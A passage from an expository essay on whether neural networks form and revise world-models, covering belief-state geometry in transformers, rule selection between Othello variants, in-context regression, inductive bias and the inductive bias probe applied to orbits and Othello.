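and if the light is green, Bayes' rule gives

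$$b' = \frac{0.8\,\bar b}{0.8\,\bar b + 0.2\,(1-\bar b)}.$$

At the start, $b = 0.5$. A green light raises it to 0.8. The machine may then have changed mode, so $b$ drops to $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2 = 0.74$. A second green light raises it to $0.592/0.644 \approx 0.92$. If the third light is red, $b$ falls to about 0.56. Even an endless run of green lights would not take $b$ above about 0.96, because the machine could always have just changed mode.

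Each round therefore combines something like the logicians' updating with something like their revision. Here $b$ first falls from 0.8 to 0.74 because the world may have changed, then rises to 0.92 because of new evidence. The learner never changes the values 0.9 and 0.8 in its formulas. If the machine started to change mode at every other step, the learner would keep applying the same two formulas and its estimates would get worse.

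### Choosing between rules

Rule selection is easier to follow if the modes are visible, since the learner then has only the rule to infer. Suppose it has two rules. Under the steady rule the machine changes mode with probability 1/6 at each step, and under the restless rule with probability 5/6. Every change of mode then favours the restless rule by five to one. The learner starts with a probability of 0.01 for the restless rule, so the odds are 1 to 99. After $n$ changes in a row, they are

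$$\frac{p(\text{restless}\mid x)}{p(\text{steady}\mid x)} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\times 5^{\,n}.$$

The probability of the restless rule is about 0.05 after one change, 0.20 after two and 0.56 after three, so three observations are enough to make an initially unlikely rule the most probable one.

If the initial probability is 0 instead, the odds are $0\times5^n = 0$ for every $n$. After a thousand changes in a row, the learner still assigns probability 1/6 to another change. No evidence can make the learner assign positive probability to a rule that started at 0 or was never in $R$.

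A network's softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, but this does not mean that every rule has one. For example, a learner that has only the steady rule gives each change of mode a probability of 1/6 and still never learns to expect the next one.

### Belief states inside a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether a trained network represents such probabilities. They generated data with hidden Markov models (HMMs), which are processes like the machine above, where the next hidden state and the next token depend only on the current hidden state. For each token $x$, a matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ while producing $x$. An ideal observer has a *belief state* $\eta$, a row of probabilities for the hidden states, and after token $x$ it becomes

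$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This does the work of both formulas for the machine in one step.

The main experiment used a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. In Shai and colleagues' version, the state stays the same with probability 0.9, and the token matches the new state with probability 0.85. Beliefs start at one third for each state. Seeing an A changes them to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and then seeing a B changes them to about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

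Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. An A maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle towards one corner, and B and C do the same for the other two. Each further token replaces every triangle with three smaller ones. The belief states an observer can reach therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

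The researchers trained a small transformer with four layers, 64 numbers per position and a context of ten tokens to predict Mess3 tokens. It never received the hidden states or the matrices. They fitted a linear map from the 64 activations after the last layer to the ideal observer's three probabilities. The resulting points closely resembled the predicted fractal. The pattern emerged gradually in training and also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so a linear map cannot produce the fractal from just any activations.

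For Mess3, the belief state and the probabilities for the next token carry the same information, and a network trained on next-token prediction would need those probabilities anyway. They carry different information in a second process, which repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. An observer who starts without knowing where in the cycle the process is can reach 36 different belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Shai and colleagues could not read these belief states from any single layer, but they could from all layers together. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states ($R^2=0.95$) much better than distances between next-token probabilities ($R^2=0.31$). The network thus keeps distinctions that don't affect the probabilities for the next token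 but do affect those for later tokens.

These experiments fit a distinction between what the weights store and what the activations track. Shai and colleagues separate learning the structure of a process, which the network does in training, from working out which state the process is in, which it does while it reads. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes the same arrangement: the geometry forms during training, and a context moves the model from point to point within it. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks contain this geometry too. But Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, and they acknowledge that they did not test whether the network carries out Bayesian updates. They also point out that infinitely many HMMs can produce the same data, so a network can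 at best recover the smallest set of variables that accounts for the data, which may not be the set its makers had in mind.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) moved the test to text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to a neighbour on a ring. A transformer with 110 million weights, trained from scratch on these documents, partly encoded the belief state. The best linear probe reached $R^2=0.49$, and its top guess was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer.

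A control network in the same experiment had trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven. The rule it learned was wrong for the ring documents, yet a probe for the belief state still reached 0.41 on them. Most of the evidence about the current direction came from the words, so the right rule added only 0.08. A probe's success in reading the state is therefore weak evidence that a network has the right rules, or that it has learned the new ones after the rules change.

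### Two games in one network

In Mess3 the rules never vary. The mixed networks of Chawla and colleagues have to keep track of a board and also work out which game they are in. Many openings are legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards and different legal moves. Let $V_g$ be the set of legal moves in game $g$ after the opening $s$. The best possible prediction for the next move $x$ is then a mixture,

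$$P(x\mid s) = \sum_{g} P(g\mid s)\,\frac{\mathbb 1[x\in V_g]}{|V_g|},$$

where $\mathbb 1[x\in V_g]$ is 1 if the move is legal in game $g$ and 0 otherwise. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each game. A game with fewer legal moves gave a higher probability to the move that was actually played, so

$$P(g\mid s)\propto P(g)\prod_{k}\frac{1}{|V_g(s_{<k})|},$$

as long as every move so far was legal in $g$. Suppose there was one turn at which Othello allowed ten moves and NoMidFlip eight, and the numbers were equal at every other turn. With equal starting probabilities, NoMidFlip now has a probability of $\tfrac{1/8}{1/8+1/10}\approx0.56$. As soon as a move is illegal in NoMidFlip, its probability falls to zero and stays there for the rest of the game.

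The network's internal boards for Othello and NoMidFlip share most of their structure. Chawla and colleagues fitted a linear probe for each game's positions, and the two probes' directions were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in early and late layers. Editing the board in NoMidFlip games worked nearly as well with the Othello probe as with the NoMidFlip probe. The remaining differences were concentrated on the squares whose state tends to differ between the two games.

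They also trained a network on both Othello and Iago, a version of Othello in which the squares have scrambled names. The probes for the two games looked unrelated (similarity 0.03), but a single rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random probes. The network represented the board with the same variables even when the squares had different names.

The network chooses between Othello and NoMidFlip in its middle layers. In layers 1 to 4, a probe for the probability of each game did no better than one that used only the raw list of moves, but from layer 5 on it was about 90% accurate. The researchers traced the choice to a short path. The MLP in layer 4 writes a signal almost only on squares where the two games imply different discs. One attention head in layer 5 passes the signal on, and the MLP in layer 5 processes it further.

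To test whether this path controls the choice, they edited its activations on openings that fit both games. Othello's share of the probability on moves legal in only one game was 0.48 without an edit, 0.68 after an edit towards Othello and 0.01 after one towards NoMidFlip. The same kind of edit to another head in layer 5 had no effect. Disabling the path had little effect on average but a large one where the games' rules conflict. The network still put 96.4% of its probability on legal moves, down from 99.9%, but the share on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115.

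Another variant, DelFlank, starts from a different position, requires only that a new disc touch one of the player's own, and removes trapped discs from the board. Random DelFlank games soon include moves that are illegal in Othello. Of 20 million, only about 19 would still be legal in both games at move 10. A network trained on both games should therefore favor Othello on the rare longer openings that are legal in both, and its activations reflect this. A probe in layer 5 recovered the Othello board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with about 67%. Edits in layer 5 no longer changed which game the network chose, but edits in layers 2 and 3 did, and they also raised accuracy on the DelFlank board from 67% to as much as 77%.

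Rule selection can thus take at least two forms. The network can keep both boards and weigh them late, or it can select one early, after which the other fades. In the second case, failing to find the DelFlank board with a probe would not show that the network had never learned DelFlank. Neither case is a revision, because both games were in the training data. The evidence for these mechanisms comes from networks trained only once each.

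### Selecting a trained task or fitting a new one

Testing whether a network can go beyond the rules it trained on requires a problem where selecting an old rule and fitting a new one give different answers. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses linear regression. Each task is a list of eight numbers, $w$. The network sees up to 16 examples, each with an input $x_j$ and a target $y_j = w\cdot x_j + \text{noise}$, and has to predict the target for the next input. In training, $w$ always came from a fixed collection of $m$ tasks, and the researchers varied $m$.

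A network that has learned exactly these tasks should weight each one by how well it fits the examples. The estimate is

$$\hat w_{\text{select}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. No other method has a lower expected error on the training tasks. Ridge regression, by contrast, ignores the collection and fits the examples directly:

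$$\hat w_{\text{fit}} = (X^{\mathsf T}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs, $y$ contains the targets and $I$ is the identity matrix. This is the best method if $w$ can be any list of eight numbers drawn from a normal distribution.

To see the difference with one number instead of eight, suppose the training tasks were lines through the origin with slopes 1 and 3, the noise variance is 0.25, and the context contains ten examples with $x=1$ and $y=5$. Selection gives a slope of 3.00, the nearest in the collection, and more examples would not change that. Ridge regression gives $50/10.25\approx4.88$ and gets closer to 5 with every further example.

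Raventós and colleagues found that transformers do both, depending on $m$. With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the selecting method and did badly on new tasks. As the number grew, it moved towards ridge regression, and with 32,768 training tasks it was about as good as ridge regression on new tasks. They also tested tasks halfway between two training tasks. The network failed on these with 32 training tasks, did better than the selecting method but not as well as ridge regression with 1,024, and matched ridge regression with 32,768.

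Training on more examples of each task made the network select more when the number of tasks was below a threshold, which lay between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$. Above the threshold, the extra training made the network fit more, although selection would have given a lower training error. The threshold roughly doubled when the number of dimensions doubled, which is modest given how fast the space of possible tasks grows. At least among the smaller networks in the study, a larger network needed more tasks before it stopped selecting.

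Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between error and complexity. They studied regression, a classification task and a task in which the network has to estimate the mix of coloured balls in an urn. In each, they modelled the network's prediction as a weighted average of a memorising predictor $P_{\text{mem}}$, which selects among the $D$ training tasks, and a generalising one $P_{\text{gen}}$, which fits any task from the wider distribution:

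$$h = q\,P_{\text{mem}} + (1-q)\,P_{\text{gen}},\qquad \log\frac{q}{1-q} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

$N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's error is on the training tasks, and the last term is the penalty for its greater complexity. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to trained networks. A predictor that memorises a long list of tasks is complex, so early in training the penalty outweighs the gain in accuracy and the network generalises. As $N$ grows, the gain becomes larger than the penalty and the network shifts to memorising. With only these three constants, the formula predicted the networks' outputs very well, with a mean $R^2$ of 0.97 for regression.

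Unlike the account of Raventós and colleagues, this one implies that there is no threshold beyond which more training only helps generalisation. The network would always drift towards memorising, but with many tasks the drift could take practically forever, because the two predictors become almost identical and $\Delta L$ approaches zero. Wurgaft and colleagues observed a slow drift of this kind even with many tasks, but in the urn task. Raventós and colleagues trained small regression networks four times longer than before and saw no such drift above the threshold. A very slow drift could have gone unnoticed, so these runs are compatible with both accounts.

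Either way, training determines whether the network selects or fits. The weight $q$ depends on $N$ and $D$, not on the current context, so examples in the prompt can change the estimated task but not the method of estimating it. However, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula on sequences from the training tasks and have not yet extended it to new tasks.

Fitting a new rule also takes more data than selecting a known one. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares ideal predictors on sequences from training tasks. The best memorising predictor approached its final accuracy after about 100 tokens, while the best generalising one needed about 10,000 to reach comparable accuracy. Selection is therefore the better method when a sequence follows a rule the network learned in training.

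### The frozen-weights argument

There is a simple argument that a network with fixed weights can never revise its world-model:

1. After training, the weights stay fixed.
2. The weights determine which prediction the network makes for every possible context.
3. Therefore only rules and variables that the weights already encode can affect its predictions.
4. A revision changes the rules or variables, beyond a choice among those the network has already learned.
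5. Therefore a network with fixed weights can update its state or select a rule, but it cannot revise its world-model.

The first two premises are correct for a standard transformer, and the fourth is a definition, but the third does not follow from the first two. Weights can encode a *procedure* for finding rules without encoding each rule that the procedure can find. For instance, the formula for ridge regression computes the slope 4.88 from the examples rather than containing it. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, had already shown that a transformer with fixed weights can use examples in its context to learn linear functions it has never seen, about as well as the standard least-squares method. They obtained similar results for decision trees and small neural networks. The equivalence that Dherin and colleagues proved between a context and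 a small change in the weights is also consistent with this.

The argument that no fixed function can arrive at a new rule would also imply that training cannot, which is false. A training program is itself a fixed function from a dataset to a trained network, and its code does not change while it runs.

A defender of the argument can answer that the procedure has a limited range. Ridge regression can find any linear function but never a sine curve, however many examples it gets. More generally, let $H$ be the set of rules that a network can come to follow, given enough data from them in its context. The weights determine $H$, so no context can enlarge it while the weights are fixed. This version of the argument is valid, but it has a weaker conclusion, that a frozen network cannot learn rules outside $H$. It leaves open how much larger $H$ is than the set of rules from training. $H$ was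 hardly larger for the regression network trained on 32 tasks, but for the one trained on 32,768 it included linear functions absent from its training.

There is evidence that the range can be narrow. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023) describes transformers trained on several classes of functions. They selected the right class with almost no loss of accuracy when it was common in their training data. But they did poorly on weighted averages of functions from different classes, and failed on functions too different from any in training. These were small models on numerical tasks, so we can't infer from this result how narrow the range of a large language model is.

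In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six larger, openly available language models long strings of the letters F, Q and V, produced by 40 HMMs. They had designed 30 of the HMMs themselves, so these are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. The weights stayed fixed, and the prompt contained only the letters. The models' prediction errors fell quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes could recover the ideal observer's belief states from the activations. The best $R^2$ for each combination of model and process was between 0.83 and 0.99.

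The models also used this information. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that encodes the belief state with the encoding of an unrelated belief, predictions became much worse, but inserting the correct belief left them about as good as before. An ideal observer's belief state depends on the matrices of the process, which the models could learn about only from the context. The models seem to have learned a new rule and then updated their state under it.

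How far it goes beyond selection is less clear. The researchers chose processes that the models could predict well, so the results don't show how often the models fail. One of the larger models was typically only about as accurate as a predictor that uses the last three to five letters. A probe fitted to one process could also read the belief states of related processes better than it should if the activations were specific to the first process. The probes may therefore be reading, in part, general-purpose information about recent letters that the models would compute for any such string.

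It is more useful to compare a rule with those the network learned in training than with everything in $H$. By that standard, a regression network that fits a new $w$ has learned a new rule, although it holds the rule only in its activations and loses it when the context ends. A defender could also count anything within $H$ as selection, even when $H$ contains infinitely many rules, and describe Wurgaft and colleagues' generalising predictor as choosing among all possible tasks. But then training never revises anything either, because it only searches among the functions that the architecture can express.

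There is less evidence of changes in the variables themselves. The regression network always has the same eight inputs and one target. The hidden states in Balcells and colleagues' experiment are better candidates for new variables because the prompt doesn't name them, but a model could encode them indirectly through general statistics of the recent letters. Experiments in which language models learn the layout of an unfamiliar graph from their context test for such changes more directly.

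## Inductive bias and what a model extrapolates

A network that could learn a new rule may still fail to learn it from the data it gets. Many rules fit any finite set of examples but give different predictions elsewhere. A network's *inductive bias* is its tendency to learn some of these rules over others, and it shapes what the network predicts beyond the examples. Researchers can therefore also look for a world-model by giving a network a little new data and seeing how it extrapolates, instead of reading its activations.

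### Why data never settle the function

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the problem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds and liked none of them. There are four ways to label the remaining two, and all four fit the data. Whatever the learner predicts, one of the four makes it right about both bowls, two make it right about one, and one makes it wrong about both. If all four are equally likely, its expected error on the untried bowls is

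$$\tfrac14\left(0+\tfrac12+\tfrac12+1\right)=\tfrac12,$$

which is no better than flipping a coin. The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, extends this to learning in general. Averaged over all possible functions with equal weight, every learner has the same expected error on inputs it has not seen.

This does not show that all learners are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that giving every function equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the six bowls then carry no information about the other two. They conclude only that any procedure that goes from data alone to a prediction must have an inductive bias. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes a learner's performance as an inner product of two vectors with one entry for each possible function. In effect, a learner does well if it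 favours the functions that are likely in the world it faces.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real data are very different from the data the no free lunch theorem assumes. They measure the complexity of a string of bits by the length of the shortest program that produces it. At most about one string in 500,000 can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string, so a random string almost never contains a usable pattern. Real datasets, by contrast, compress well. Goldblum and colleagues also found that GPT-3 assigns higher probability to simpler number sequences, and that language models with random weights do too, so some of the bias toward simplicity exists before training.

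### Architecture, optimiser and earlier training

We can distinguish the main sources of inductive bias in a network with only two weights. Suppose its output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and it has a single training example, the input $(1,2)$ with target 5. Every pair of weights with $w_1+2w_2=5$ fits this example perfectly.

Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input. From $(0,0)$, it ends at $(1,2)$. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, so both weights move equally and end at $(\tfrac53,\tfrac53)$. If earlier training had left the weights at $(3,0)$, gradient descent would take them to $(3.4,\,0.8)$. All three solutions fit the example exactly, but for the new input $(1,0)$ they predict 1, 1.67 and 3.4.

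In practice, nobody can infer a large network's inductive bias from its design. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that the optimiser affects what kind of solution a network learns as well as how fast it learns, and that designers could use it to introduce biases much as they use architecture. According to *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (2026), different optimisers with the same training objective often reach solutions that generalise differently. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) identifies the initial weights as another source of bias, and notes that most measures of complexity are too coarse to distinguish one architecture from another.

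Architecture differs from the other sources in that it can rule out some solutions whatever the training data. Suppose the small network had a single weight and used it twice, so that its output was $w(x_1+x_2)$. With either optimiser and from any starting point, it would end at $w=\tfrac53$ and predict 1.67 for $(1,0)$, as the two-weight network does after training with Adam. Suppose the training data also included the input $(1,0)$ with target 1. The two-weight network could fit both examples by moving to $(1,2)$, but the one-weight network could not, however long it trained, because the first example requires $w=\tfrac53$ and the second requires $w=1$.

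### Assumptions that new data cannot reach

The same difference can arise for something we would call a belief. Imagine a network that receives photographs of two children, as lists of numbers $v_1$ and $v_2$, and gives a score for whether they are siblings:

$$y(v_1,v_2)=v_1^{\mathsf T}A\,v_2.$$

Siblinghood is symmetric, so the order of the photographs should not matter. One version of the network learns every entry of the matrix $A$ separately and, given good data, ends up with a very nearly symmetric matrix. Another version stores only the entries on and above the diagonal and mirrors them, so its matrix is symmetric whatever it learns. On ordinary pairs of photographs, both versions behave as if siblinghood is symmetric.

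Then the task changes, and the score should be high only if the first child is the *older* sibling. The two orders now need different scores, and the difference between them is

$$y(v_1,v_2)-y(v_2,v_1)=v_1^{\mathsf T}(A-A^{\mathsf T})\,v_2.$$

Further training can make this nonzero in the network that learned its symmetry. It is always zero in the network with built-in symmetry, so that network can do no better than give each order of any pair of siblings a probability of one half.

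Ludwig Wittgenstein made a comparable distinction in *On Certainty*, notes from the last years of his life. He suggested that we hold some certainties fixed, without inferring them from evidence, so that we can ask other questions. He compared them to the hinges on which a door turns. Symmetry is such a hinge for the second network and an ordinary belief for the first, but their behaviour did not show this difference before the task changed.

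The comparison with Wittgenstein's certainties is imperfect, partly because his examples include plain facts, such as that the Earth existed long before one's birth. A language model would hold such a fact in its weights, along with facts about minor celebrities, and fine-tuning could change either. Wittgenstein also compared these certainties to a riverbed, which shifts more slowly than the water. The riverbed is a better comparison for biases that come from the optimiser or from earlier training, since enough data can overcome them. Only the architecture can exclude a rule completely, like the learner that gives it an initial probability of exactly zero, and even that limit may be overcome in a larger system. For example, if a later layer also received the photographs in order, it could correct the symmetric score.

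A transformer has a few hard limits of this sort, such as its number of layers, its context length and how its input is split into tokens. None of them is specific to boards or planets, so researchers have to measure whether a trained transformer tends to extrapolate in line with a particular world.

### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this, called an *inductive bias probe*. It uses only a network's predictions after a small amount of further training and, despite its name, does not read activations.

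The test needs a postulated world-model: a set of states and a function $\phi$ that assigns a state to each input. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and $\phi$ gives the resulting board. The researchers create a small dataset in which the output depends only on the state, for example by giving each board a 0 or a 1 at random. They fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset and record its predictions for other inputs. They repeat this with a fresh copy for each new dataset. For Othello, they used 100 datasets of 100 examples each.

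Let $\hat m_D$ be the function that the network learns from dataset $D$. If its inductive bias matches the postulated world-model, it should treat two inputs alike when they lead to the same state. The score for this, the *inductive bias towards respecting state*, is

$$\text{R-IB}=\mathbb E\big[\mathbb 1(\hat m_D(X_i)=\hat m_D(X_j))\;\big|\;\phi(X_i)=\phi(X_j)\big],$$

where $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 otherwise, and the average runs over datasets and pairs of inputs. A network that always gave the same answer would get a perfect score, so the test also needs an *inductive bias towards distinguishing state*:

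$$\text{D-IB}=1-\mathbb E\big[\mathbb 1(\hat m_D(X_i)=\hat m_D(X_j))\;\big|\;\phi(X_i)\neq\phi(X_j)\big].$$

Suppose there are four inputs. Inputs $a$ and $b$ lead to state 1, and inputs $c$ and $d$ lead to state 2. Fine-tuning on three datasets gives three functions:

| | $a$ (state 1) | $b$ (state 1) | $c$ (state 2) | $d$ (state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
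| $f_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pairs with the same state are $ab$ and $cd$. Both agree under $f_1$, one agrees under $f_2$ and both agree under $f_3$, so R-IB is $5/6\approx0.83$. The pairs with different states are $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ and $bd$. None agree under $f_1$, two agree under $f_2$ and all four agree under $f_3$, so D-IB is $1-6/12=0.5$.

If the third dataset happened to give both states a 1, then $f_3$ is correct and the only mistake is $f_2(d)$. Without that mistake, the scores would be 1 and 0.67. Even an ideal learner does not reach a D-IB of 1 by this formula, because random labels sometimes give different states the same output. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

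The test does not measure whether predictions are correct. With random labels, one board's label gives no information about another's, just as the six bowls of oatmeal give no information about the other two under the no-free-lunch assumption. A learner can carry a label over only between lists of moves with the same board, and only if it treats those lists as the same.

### Good orbits and poor forces

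In the best-known use of the test, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that every position became a pair of tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token. A hundred steps ahead, the model's mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

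Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, from the observation that they are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force,

$$F= G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers wanted to know whether the transformer extrapolates like Newton. The state here consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, so exact agreement between predictions is too strict a criterion. They measured how close two predictions are on average,

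$$\hat I(x_i,x_j)=-\,\mathbb E_D\big[(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j))^2\big],$$

and compared this with the same quantity for an *oracle*, a simple learner that receives the true state as its input. Inputs that the oracle treats alike should be alike for the transformer too. After fine-tuning on 100 small datasets, they often were not. The transformer gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

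The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, they looked for the law behind its predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They got a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not contain the distance. When they applied the same method to the predictions of an oracle that had the true state and the same training examples, they got Newton's law all five times.

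The five formulas support the conclusion that the transformer's predictions follow no simple law of gravity, even though it was trained on 20 billion tokens of orbits. Vafa and colleagues go further and conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for that, because all five describe the predictions of one fine-tuned network, and a search for short formulas can return very different ones when no short formula fits well.

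### Legal moves instead of boards

The other two tests used simpler worlds, a *lattice* and Othello. In the lattice, an agent moves left, moves right or stays still on a line of up to five positions, and the network receives only the moves. After training, the next move that the networks predicted as most probable was legal in every case for the lattice and in at least 99% of cases for Othello. The table shows the scores for three of the five types of network. An LSTM is an older recurrent design, and Mamba-2 is a more recent alternative to the transformer. The untrained networks started the small tasks from random weights.

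| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Training on the lattice made all three types of model respect the state more, though the transformer still did worse than the other two. Training on 20 million Othello games did not change the transformer's R-IB but lowered its D-IB, so it became more likely to treat different boards as the same.

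Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves. Two boards can differ in many discs and still allow the same moves, in which case the difference doesn't matter for predicting the next token. They therefore measured D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and for pairs with different legal moves. For the trained transformer, it was 0.46 for the first group and 0.63 for the second. It was also lower for the first group in every type of network and in both worlds. When they fine-tuned networks to output the board, the result often had discs in the wrong colour but still allowed the right set of moves.

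This would matter if the rules changed. Under NoMidFlip, boards that allow the same moves in ordinary Othello can allow different moves a few turns later. A network that groups these boards has to learn to separate them before it can learn the new rule.

The researchers also tested whether the scores predict how well a network learns useful new tasks, such as saying whether black or white has more discs. They report correlations of 0.48 to 0.96 between accuracy and the ratio $\text{R-IB}/(1-\text{D-IB})$, but don't give the sign. A recalculation from their tables, over all ten trained and untrained networks, gives correlations of the same size, but negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse. One reason is an untrained recurrent network that gave different answers to almost everything. Its D-IB was 0.99, which gave it by far the highest ratio, but its results were among the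 worst. R-IB alone correlates positively with transfer, at roughly 0.5 to 0.8. The evidence thus supports a link between respecting the state and learning new tasks, but doesn't support using the published ratio to show it.

Even this weaker link holds poorly for the transformer. Training on Othello raised its accuracy on the disc-counting task from 75% to 96% but did not improve its R-IB, so it had clearly learned something useful about the board that the probe did not detect.

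### A state that is encoded but does not guide extrapolation

The inductive bias probe tests what a network relies on when it learns a new task, whereas the work on activations tested what a network encodes and uses for the task it was trained on. The Othello scores therefore don't necessarily contradict the findings that linear probes read the board almost perfectly and that edits to the encoded board changed the predicted moves.

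The network with two weights suggests a way to reconcile the results. Gradient descent gave more weight to the second input because it was larger. A fine-tuned network may likewise rely on whatever varies most in its activations, while the full board is present only in smaller differences. A linear probe with many labelled examples can amplify those differences, but a hundred examples of a new task may be too few for fine-tuning to do the same. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

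Each method has a limitation. Vafa and colleagues note that a linear probe's result depends on how the researcher labels the state, as the difference between "black" and "mine" showed. Their own test depends only on which inputs share a state, so it gives the same result with either label. But it requires further training, which changes the network being tested.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this caused the failure in the orbital experiment. They repeated the experiment and first fitted a linear probe for the force to the network's activations, with the network's weights frozen. On 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. The correlation fell to 0.05 when they fine-tuned the whole network to predict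 the force, and to 0.65 when they fine-tuned only the last layer.

Internò and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning, speed and distance were harder to read from the neurons whose weights had changed the most, while mass was not. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, whereas the original training data covered a wide range. They conclude that the network had encoded the relevant physics and that fine-tuning on narrow data overwrote it.

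Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. On simulations of exploding stars, networks predicted the next state badly, and a linear probe could barely recover the energy from them (correlation 0.21 at best). Full fine-tuning reached a correlation of 0.71, presumably because the network learned the task from the new examples.

This objection is strong against reading a poor score as proof that the physics is absent, but weaker against the claim about inductive bias. If a few examples lead a network to discard distance and speed, it did not have a strong preference for functions of distance and speed. The oracle recovered Newton's law from the same kind of examples, so they contained enough information for a learner that started from the right state. Both findings matter for revision, because a network can encode the variables that a new rule needs and still lose them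 while it learns the rule.

The amount of new data also affects the scores. When Vafa and colleagues increased the number of examples per Othello dataset from 10 to 500, the transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85. With few examples, a network tends to give the same answer for every input. With more, it starts to distinguish between inputs, including some that it should treat alike. A pair of scores therefore describes a network at a particular dataset size. The number of training steps made much less difference.

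Choosing which world-model to postulate is also difficult, and Vafa and colleagues list this as a limitation. A low score shows that a network does not extrapolate by the proposed states, but not what it uses instead. Grouping by legal moves was a second guess that happened to fit, and they had no such guess for the planets.

We also can't conclude much about large language models from these results. The researchers ran a small test on three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), all since superseded. They gave each model the positions of a planet at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying it was a force. Most of the predictions of the force at the other times were poor, and none of the fitted formulas was Newton's law. The models had certainly been trained on text about gravity, so their failure was in recognising where it applied. The researchers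 put the data in the prompt rather than fine-tuning the models on it, and they tested only five solar systems.

### Kepler or Newton

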